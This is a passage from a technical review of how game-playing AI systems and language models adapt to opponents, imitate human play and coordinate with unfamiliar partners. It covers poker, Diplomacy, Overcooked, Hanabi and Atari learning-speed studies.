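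One test was an auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. At equilibrium, everyone bids 75% of what the item is worth to them. The agents started with advice to bid 90%. Over 15 rounds of revision, agents using the new system stayed close to the equilibrium, while agents that revised their advice without such tests drifted away from it. In a second test, where firms choose how much to produce, the new system also ended closer to equilibrium, by a modest margin (0.065 against 0.077 on the researchers' measure of distance).

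Like the past players in AlphaStar's league, the saved opponents stop an agent from adjusting only to whoever it met last. But the system, which was tested without human players, succeeds largely by rejecting changes. It makes agents steadier in a group where everyone is learning, which is different from quickly noticing one opponent's new habit.

### Safe play and exploitation in poker

Poker involves the same trade-off as rock-paper-scissors between playing safely and exploiting an opponent. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and a player with a worthless hand bets another 100. The bluff wins 100 chips if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent folds half the time. Against someone who folds 70% of the time, it gains 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips on average, so the player should bluff with every worthless hand. But if the opponent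 notices and starts calling every time, each bluff loses 100 chips.

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018, awarded two prizes in each event, often to different programs. One went to the program that won the most money in total, which favoured programs good at exploiting weak opponents, and the other went to the program that was hardest to beat.

The most famous poker programs avoided risky attempts to exploit their opponents' mistakes. In 2017, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals by about $1.8 million in simulated money at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each night during the match, it worked out better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its stored strategy covered only roughly. These changes repaired gaps in its own strategy and weren't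 meant to exploit any particular professional's mistakes.

Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It learned a basic strategy through self-play and refined it by searching ahead during each hand. Like its predecessor and the Generals.io agent, it won without adjusting to individual opponents' habits.

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent's habits to some extent and still play safely. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes methods that try to profit from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. One approach is to risk only what the opponent has already lost through errors. If those errors have been worth five chips so far, the player can risk up to five on a guess about the opponent's habits and still break even in the worst case.

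Such methods usually need an exact equilibrium to start from, and no-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute one. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only that the player will do no worse than the worst result its approximate strategy could already suffer. Other researchers train programs to adapt in much smaller games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that uses the history of many hands to learn both to exploit weak players and to remain competitive against equilibrium ones. It plays Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, simplified games with only a few cards. *StratFormer* (2026) also uses a small game, with 936 distinguishable situations, so that the researchers can compute exactly how exploitable a player is.

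### Language models at poker

Language models can read a long history of hands without special training, and the platform Kaggle designed a contest to see whether they adapt to it. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play two-player no-limit hold'em in blocks of 100 hands. Each model received the full history of the current block, including both players' private cards from every completed hand, so it could see when its opponent had bluffed. The researchers instructed the models to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

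Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. They played every series of deals twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. An earlier public contest, PokerBattle, had only about 3,800 hands per model.

GPT-5.2 came first and had a winning record against all nine opponents. It won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets, and players started each hand with 100 of them. Grok 4 came third with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three opponents. It made much of its profit by beating weak opponents heavily, as the programs that won the most money in older competitions often did.

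The contest was set up to measure adaptation, but total winnings don't show whether GPT-5.2 learned its opponents' habits or played better poker from the first hand. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave up its big blind 43.8% of the time when the other player raised before the shared cards appeared. An adaptive opponent would have started raising more often against it, but the published averages combine all opponents and don't show how play changed within a block. Kaggle has released the hands, so researchers could compare the first 20 hands of each block with the last 20. They could also rerun the contest without the history and see how much the winnings fell.

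*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI models in a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players make rising bids about the digits in everyone's hands. The models played against Solly, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that the models weren't adjusting to the other players or using the game's history. That reasoning may not reflect everything that determined the moves, and the models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, are now old. Still, even if other models use history well in rock-paper-scissors, a model that can use it doesn't necessarily do so in every game.

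### People testing a model

No published experiment appears to have asked people to find a way to beat a current language model and then change their approach once the model adjusts. The closest is probably *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either GPT-5.2 or another person. The researchers estimated which strategies people used against the model, but they mainly studied how conversation affects cooperation.

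A direct test wouldn't be difficult. People could play several hundred rounds against one model, with a prize for winning and instructions to change their plan whenever it stopped working. The researchers would count how many rounds the model lost before it countered each new plan, and check whether it could still counter an old plan when the person tried it again.

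## Learning from human games and playing with unfamiliar partners

A system can also prepare to play with people by learning from records of human games. If the records cover enough of what people do, a stranger's behaviour may already be familiar to the system.

### Predicting human moves

The chess website Lichess has records of more than a billion games between people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used some of them to train Maia, a set of nine networks that predict which move a person will make. Each network learned from the games of players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Maia was trained the same way as AlphaGo's imitation network, but it doesn't search ahead when it plays.

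Each network is most accurate for players near its own skill band. Weakening an ordinary chess program doesn't produce this pattern. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead the program Stockfish could search, the stronger versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weaker ones did.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that Maia's top-ranked move matched the person's move about 51% of the time for the 1100 rating band and 53% for the 1900 band. The weakest networks seem to play better than the people they imitate, because choosing the most common move filters out individual mistakes. But the 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points worse than the people it imitates, probably because strong players calculate ahead and Maia doesn't.

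Maia represents a typical player of a given strength, so it doesn't distinguish between one 1500-rated player and another. Researchers have retrained it on individual players' games, but *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that this improved predictions only for players with about 5,000 or more games. Someone playing ten games a day would need over a year to produce that many. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) aims to use fewer games by starting from what a model has already learned about similar players. Predicting someone's whole style is admittedly harder than noticing one habit, as MaNa did when he beat AlphaStar.

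### Why errors grow outside the recorded games

A system that imitates human players learns what people do in the positions they reach. A small mistake may take it to a position that is rare in the records, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the positions it learned from. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data.

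Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each move, and after its first mistake all its later moves are bad too. It will make about two bad moves on average in a 20-move game and about seven in a 40-move game. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4. Without recovery, the average number of bad moves grows roughly with the square of the game's length, as long as errors are rare.

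An opponent can cause the same problem with one unfamiliar move, even if the imitator has made no mistake. Imitation alone therefore prepares a system poorly for strategies unlike those in its training data.

One remedy, DAgger, is to let the imitator play, ask an expert what to do in the positions it reaches, and add the answers to its training data. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), this can reduce the growth in errors from quadratic to linear. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, errors still grow quadratically even when the imitator can consult an expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) finds that many standard tests are easy enough for plain imitation to do well. With DAgger, the imitator still relies on the expert for corrections and can't work out for itself how to deal with a new strategy.

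### A penalty for straying from human play

Self-play makes a system stronger, but it can also make its play less human. To limit this, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward. If *τ* is the imitation network's choice of moves and *π* is the system's own, the system maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. The number *λ* sets how much the difference matters. If *Q(a)* is the expected reward from move *a*, the best compromise is

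$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The table works this out for three moves with invented values.

| Move | How often people play it | Expected reward | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.1 | *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.50 | 78% | 58% | under 0.1% |
| B | 18% | 0.60 | 19% | 35% | 6% |
| C | 2% | 0.65 | 2% | 7% | 94% |

The system copies people when *λ* is large and plays the move it estimates to be best when *λ* is small. A move that people never make has a *τ* of zero, so the system never plays it, however good it is.

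AlphaGo's search had a similar effect, because it favoured moves that its policy network gave a high probability. Jacob and colleagues added this kind of search to Maia. With only 50 simulations per move, its accuracy in predicting the moves of players in the 1900 rating band rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In chess and Go, some search settings won more than 90% of games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty for departing from human play, mainly to help it explore.

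### Diplomacy without conversation

Playing like a human matters more when players need each other's help. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but researchers have also studied a version without conversation, in which players signal their intentions only through their moves.

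In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. But an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86% of games against its strongest configuration.

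In seven-player games, DORA's results depended on who the other players were. A player as strong as the other six would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA also did badly against six copies from a separate training run, scoring 7.5%, and 3.2% when the two runs were swapped. Each run had apparently produced its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack.

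An agent that starts self-play from a network that imitates people still drifts away from human play as training continues. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the penalty in place throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it predicts their moves using a range of *λ* values. It chooses its own moves with a low *λ*, which leaves it freer to pick the strongest reply to the fairly human play it expects from others.

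Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games, and the table ranks them among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
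| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learning to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Pure self-play | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so Diplodocus may not be better than BRBot or the best people. But both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA. DORA had beaten top players in one-on-one games, but it scored slightly below average in a group of people, whose customs it had never learned.

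### Cicero

Cicero, from the technology company Meta, played the full game of Diplomacy, including conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, drew on 125,261 human games, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million messages in total. Cicero first predicts what each player would do, based on the board, recent moves and their conversation with Cicero. A planning algorithm then adjusts these predictions, on the assumption that players want to do well but stay close to human habits. Cicero chooses a good response to the predicted moves, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. Filters remove most nonsensical messages, along with messages that would reveal too much to an enemy.

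Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This comparison exaggerates Cicero's lead because any points it gains lower the other six players' scores. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each player would get from an equal split among seven.

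Cicero did respond to what individual players told it. In one example, playing as France, it proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own forces. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% confidence and kept its armies on the coast. When England demanded that France leave two territories undefended, Cicero refused.

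These responses rely on what people generally do after such messages. Cicero considered conversations only in terms of the current turn's moves. It didn't plan how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, or learn from one game to the next. Diplodocus scored about as well without any messages, so knowing how people usually play may account for much of Cicero's success. However, the two agents played different versions of the game against different people. Cicero's league was also anonymous, so the result, like that of AlphaStar's ladder test, provides little evidence about repeated play.

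### Private conventions in Overcooked and Hanabi

In a fully cooperative game, a player gains no advantage from a partner's mistake, as they would from an opponent's. Researchers usually study such games with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without practising together or agreeing on anything in advance.

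Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained by self-play in a cooking game worked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a network that imitated people. One agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

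Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with a partner that imitated people, using about 16 recorded human games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this agent did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the simulated partner, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

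Hanabi, a cooperative card game, leaves even more room for private conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

### Removing arbitrary choices

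Suppose two players win a prize if they press the same one of ten levers. The prize is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents trained together will settle on one of the nine and always win 1. But agents from separate training runs would choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. They would do much better to press the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

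A method called other-play teaches agents to find such choices by randomly swapping the labels of equivalent options for one partner, so a habit such as "always press the third lever" stops working. Another method, off-belief learning, trains agents to interpret a hint without assuming that the partner is following a private code.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested several kinds of Hanabi agent with 241 people, each of whom played four games with each of two agents. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. But people didn't always prefer the agents that scored well with unfamiliar AI partners. Tests with people are expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers networks that play Hanabi like people as standard test partners. Such stand-ins may miss some of what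 people do, as the Overcooked study showed.

Language models might do better, since they are trained on so much text about how people coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch on a light as a free signal or give up 5 points to show him the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. If strangers are equally likely to interpret the light either way, using it earns nothing on average, while showing the animal guarantees 5 points.

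Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called that the natural convention. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 then showed Bob the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whatever the animal was.

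Stronger models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When all the models received the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, they consistently chose the safe 5 points, but sharing principles requires an agreement in advance. The game is too short for a model to learn its partner's code, so it tests reasoning about a stranger more than adaptation.

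### Varied partners and kitchens

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play partners separately, so that they developed different conventions, and saved copies of each at beginner, intermediate and expert level. They then trained a new agent to work with all the saved copies. In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to the other agents. The new agent had learned without any human games, yet did better than an agent trained with imitations of people.

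The less skilled partners were essential. The table shows the average number of deliveries in simulated games.

| Test partner | Trained with beginners, intermediates and experts | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Most Overcooked agents also train in the kitchen where researchers later test them. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that practice in many kitchens might teach an agent more general ways of working together. Later researchers found that this helped self-play agents coordinate with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Their agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its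 partner.

In a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at the same goal, agents trained on varied layouts alone still developed conventions that new partners didn't share. When both the layout and the partner were new, such an agent scored about half as much as one trained with varied layouts and varied partners. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score and people rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. In tests with AI partners in 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in only one kitchen failed, while the new agent did well.

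### Coverage or adaptation?

Varied training seems to help mostly because agents meet more kinds of partner. Strouse and colleagues trained some agents with 32 different partners, all of them experts, and these agents did badly with beginners. If training with varied partners had given them a general ability to adapt, they should have done better.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also suggests that covering a range of conventions in training helps. Its agent, CoMeDi, trains with a set of deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. In situations where the conventions called for different actions, the most common convention was the best match for play only half the time, so the agent needed to know several.

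Some agents also use what they see of a partner to decide how to play. Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill level from their agent's internal state. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works out during play which group of known partners a new one resembles, then switches to the strategy it has learned for that group. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports good results with people, but limits its claim to partners whose strategies are similar to those in training.

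This is adaptation during play, although the agent chooses among responses it learned beforehand. Such adaptation doesn't always help. An earlier version of the same work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), found that a simpler agent without such a model of its partner did better in a kitchen where each cook has a fixed role.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that failed to cooperate when its partner had a goal that never came up in training. In one Overcooked kitchen, cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Self-play partners therefore learned to use only onions, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent ruined the plan.

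## People and machines learning the same new games

An Overcooked agent that has practised with dozens of partners may have little left to learn when it meets a new one. To measure learning, researchers give people and machines the same unfamiliar game and plot their scores against how much they have played.

### Minutes against hours

Lake and colleagues used Frostbite, a game about building igloos, as a test case. DeepMind's network, DQN, practiced for 924 hours but scored less than 10% as much as a professional tester who had practiced for two. Two improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. The first of these was below 3.5% after two hours and at 19% after 116 hours, while pressing buttons at random gets about 1.5%.

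Two researchers who co-wrote the paper played Frostbite after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes and the other 6,710 after no more than 20, while the tester's average was 4,335. These scores come from single games by people with a stake in the result, so they are weak evidence.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) tested 127 people recruited online. Each played one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes, knowing only which keys to use. The researchers compared them with Double DQN, an improved version of DeepMind's network. They chose two games at which people beat the fully trained network and two at which it beats people. People did better than random play within the first minute. They reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of the games, and in all four it took them only a few minutes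 to pass the score that Double DQN had reached after 115 hours.

The human curves look a little better than they should because they show each player's best score so far, which can never fall, whereas the tester's score is an average over many games. But this can't explain a difference between minutes and more than a hundred hours.

Tsividis and colleagues also had some people watch a video or read the manual before playing Frostbite. People who did neither averaged 356 points in their first game. Those who watched an 86-second video of a good player averaged 1,144, and those who read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848. The video's viewers might simply have copied the moves they saw. The manual's readers had no moves to copy, so they must have worked out how to play from a description of the game, which DQN has no way to do. This suggests that the readers had built a model of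 how the game works.

### When familiar things look strange

If people learn quickly because they recognise birds, keys and ladders, disguising them should slow learning down. Tsividis and colleagues found that blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference to people's scores in their first game (417 points against 356). They argue that knowing about real birds is little help, since the birds in Frostbite push the player backwards. But the water, ice floes and igloo were still recognisable.

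In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and takes it to a door. They then changed how things looked while leaving the rules and layout the same. A different group of 120 people played each main version, without being told the goal.

| What changed | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
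|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Dangers looked like treats, and the key and door like dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid the real objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
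| All these cues disappeared | 20 minutes | 40 |

Decoys hurt players' performance more than plain blocks did. A player who sees a plain block on an otherwise empty platform can't tell what it is but knows it is worth walking over to. Players lose that clue when every spot has its own coloured block. The average for the last version probably understates its difficulty, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they did so only by memorising the route.

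People slow down a great deal when a game's graphics are disguised, but they were still faster than the machines of the time. Dubey and colleagues made a smaller game that a learning program could also finish. People took about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and about 6,500 with disguised ones. The program took about 4 million in both cases, so the disguise cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

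Some of what remained also came from prior knowledge, since players could still assume that things fall down and that the left arrow moves them left. When the researchers removed the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys all at once, they found the game extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

What people know can also mislead them. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards lay hidden in what looked like empty space. The 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

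### Two hours of Atari

Machines have since become much faster learners. A standard test called Atari 100k gives a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which it must learn separately from scratch. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 111 minutes of play, about as long as DeepMind's tester practised. Researchers convert the results to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{system's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

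A score of 0% means no better than random play, and 100% means as good as the tester.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first system to beat the tester on average within these limits. Its mean score was 194.3% and its median was 109.0%. DQN's mean was 220% and its median was 96%, after 500 times as much play.

EfficientZero learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaGo searches through moves. It gets more out of each frame in three ways. First, it compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually happened, so it learns from every step and not only from the rare ones that score points. Second, it predicts the total reward over a stretch of play instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for instance, a player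 can easily tell that a motionless opponent will miss the ball without knowing on which frame the point will be scored. Third, it re-evaluates old experience with its current model, because an earlier, weaker version of the system chose the moves that followed.

Later systems improved on these results in different ways. BBF, the system in *Bigger, Better, Faster* by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), reached human level without planning ahead. It uses a larger network, learns from each experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network so that its earliest games don't have too much influence on what it learns. EfficientZero V2, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), raised the mean to 242.8% and the median to 128.6%.

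A few easy games inflate the mean scores. In Breakout, EfficientZero V2 scored 400 points against the tester's 30.5, or about 1,380% on the common scale. That one game adds 53 percentage points to the mean over 26 games. EfficientZero V2 beat the tester in 15 games and lost in 11. It scored nothing in Freeway, where the original EfficientZero had scored 21.8 against the tester's 29.6. In Private Eye it scored 100 points, while the tester scored almost 70,000.

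For this reason some researchers average only the middle half of the scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports that, on that measure, training five networks together and averaging their estimates raised BBF's score from 84% to 96%. A single network about as large as the five combined scored 72%. Every system ran on a setting that uses less compute than BBF's best setting, with which Schwarzer and colleagues had already passed 100%.

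Machines therefore no longer need hundreds of hours to play Atari as well as a person. But the test compares scores after two hours, and many people need less time than that. In Frostbite, for example, people in the 2017 experiment reached the tester's level within 15 minutes, while after 111 minutes EfficientZero V2 was at 25% of that level and BBF at 54%. The 26 games also leave out those that require advanced exploration or memory. And researchers choose their designs by comparing results on these same games, which is a kind of practice that the two hours don't include.

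### Guess the rules, test them, plan

Atari 100k systems start each game with almost no knowledge. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which starts with some of the knowledge they think people have. It assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them move or chase others, and that things happen when two objects touch. It then looks for the game's specific rules that explain what it observes.

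EMPA weighs possible rules with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{what happened}) \propto P(\text{what happened} \mid \text{rules}) \times P(\text{rules})$$

Suppose a red block moves one square to the right three times in a row. One hypothesis is that it always moves right, which makes these moves certain. Another is that at each step it stays put or moves in one of four directions, all with equal probability, which gives these moves a probability of (1/5)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 125. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 125/126, or more than 99%. Three steps are enough because EMPA considers only simple rules of this kind.

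The system seeks out informative events. If it has no record of its character touching a green block, it plans a route to the nearest one, even if that takes many steps. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates the results of different actions and breaks the goal into parts, such as fetching a key before going to the door. If touching green turns out to be fatal, its plans avoid green from then on. People also touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

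The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each one. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours differed from player to player. People usually finished within about 1,000 actions, so they learned quickly even without pictures of keys and monsters. The researchers scored learning efficiency as

$$\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

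A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who completes only two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, which is about 1,600 times lower. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency, above or below, on 79 of the 90 games, and beat people on roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

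EMPA's learning speed depends heavily on built-in knowledge. It looks for rules in the Video Game Description Language, the same language the designers used to write the games. The search isn't trivial, because there are more than 10<sup>37</sup> possible games with ten kinds of object, but the right one is always, or nearly always, among the candidates. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret an image. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not do as well in a world that doesn't match its built-in assumptions. The experiment shows that the right prior knowledge can produce human-like learning speed, but not how a machine could get that knowledge without a programmer.

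### Reasoning models join the comparison

Language models may have picked up such knowledge from text. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with Double DQN, EfficientZero V2, EMPA and 32 people who had played in a brain scanner. Five of the reasoning models came from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek.

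Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. Later levels added new objects and rules. The two groups of participants played five of the same games and a different sixth. Botos and colleagues count each group's games separately, so their twelve games include only seven different titles.

At each step, a model received text listing the colour and position of every object, the score, and what its character was carrying. Its context also included everything that had happened so far, including its earlier reasoning. Its weights never changed, so any improvement came from in-context learning.

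DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning in a game called Zelda gives an idea of how this works. The model began without knowing which object it controlled. It chose "up", noticed that the dark blue object had moved up, and concluded that this was its character. After its first win, it worked out that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it touched a gold object, lost, and considered that gold might be an enemy rather than a treasure.

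The table compares the players. The steps to a first win are averages of each game's median, counting only levels that the player eventually won.

| Player | Levels won | Steps to first win | Distance from human results | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 73 | – | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 11–65% | 61–121 | 0.28–0.65 | 45–88 |
| EMPA | 64% | 312 | 0.49 | 34 |
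| EfficientZero V2 | – | 173 | 3.22 | 40 |
| Double DQN | 28% | 4,657 | 3.07 | 189 |

The distance is the average amount by which a player's first-win times would have to shift to match the human distribution. Botos and colleagues calculate it from the logarithms of the step counts. If these are natural logarithms, as the other figures suggest, a distance of 0.28 means that times typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3.07 by a factor of about 22.

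The figures for EMPA are not very consistent. A distance of 0.49 suggests a factor of 1.6, but 312 steps is more than four times the human figure. The 312 comes from a table that calls the agent "EMPA 2.0", so it may describe a different version. EfficientZero V2 first practised on three easier levels of each game. Its distance includes that practice, but its 173 steps seem to leave it out.

Step counts also leave out the levels a player never won, so a low average can be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, needed 61 steps on average, fewer than people did, but it won 12 of 108 levels, presumably the easy ones. DeepSeek V3.2 is much better evidence of human-like learning, because it won 70 of the 108 levels and averaged 71 steps.

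The share of levels won, however, is unfair to the models. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, so someone who failed the second level could still win the other eight. A model had to win twice in a row before moving on, so one that got stuck on the second level never reached the seven after it. In a separate table, which seems to count only the levels each player reached, DeepSeek V3.2 won 87% and people won 76%. That comparison probably favours the models, since a model that got stuck early never faced the hardest levels. The fairest conclusion is that the best models were roughly as good as people at these games, and the smallest model was much worse.

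#### The second win

People usually won a level much faster the second time because they knew what to do. The models improved less. Some of them repeated their first winning route exactly, including the detours. For example, a model might have gone to the door, found that it needed a key, fetched the key and returned. On the next attempt it went to the door first again, sometimes even though its reasoning had already included the shorter route. Smaller models also repeated old routes when other characters had moved.

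Counting the steps to a first win can't reveal this kind of failure to adapt. The larger Qwen models repeated themselves less, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all, so the problem may disappear as models improve.

The better models relied heavily on reasoning. When the researchers turned it off and left only the record of observations and actions, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from winning 65% of levels to 18%. All eight models then won between 13% and 31%, so the smallest, which had won 11% with reasoning, must have improved slightly.

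None of the games tested whether players could give up a rule they had already learned. Later levels added rules but never contradicted earlier ones, so an object that was safe at first never became deadly. Botos and colleagues recommend adding such reversals, which would be more like facing an opponent who changes strategy halfway through a game.

### What the brain comparison measures

While people played, the scanner measured changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, which indicate roughly where brain cells are active. Botos and colleagues later fed each model the game states that a person had seen. They recorded the numbers inside the model's network as it processed each state, without having it play or reason.

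The researchers then looked for a formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's numbers. They fitted it on two-thirds of the levels and tested it on the rest, controlling for other influences such as button presses and which game the person was playing. If the formula predicts activity on new levels, the model and the brain must represent some of the same information.

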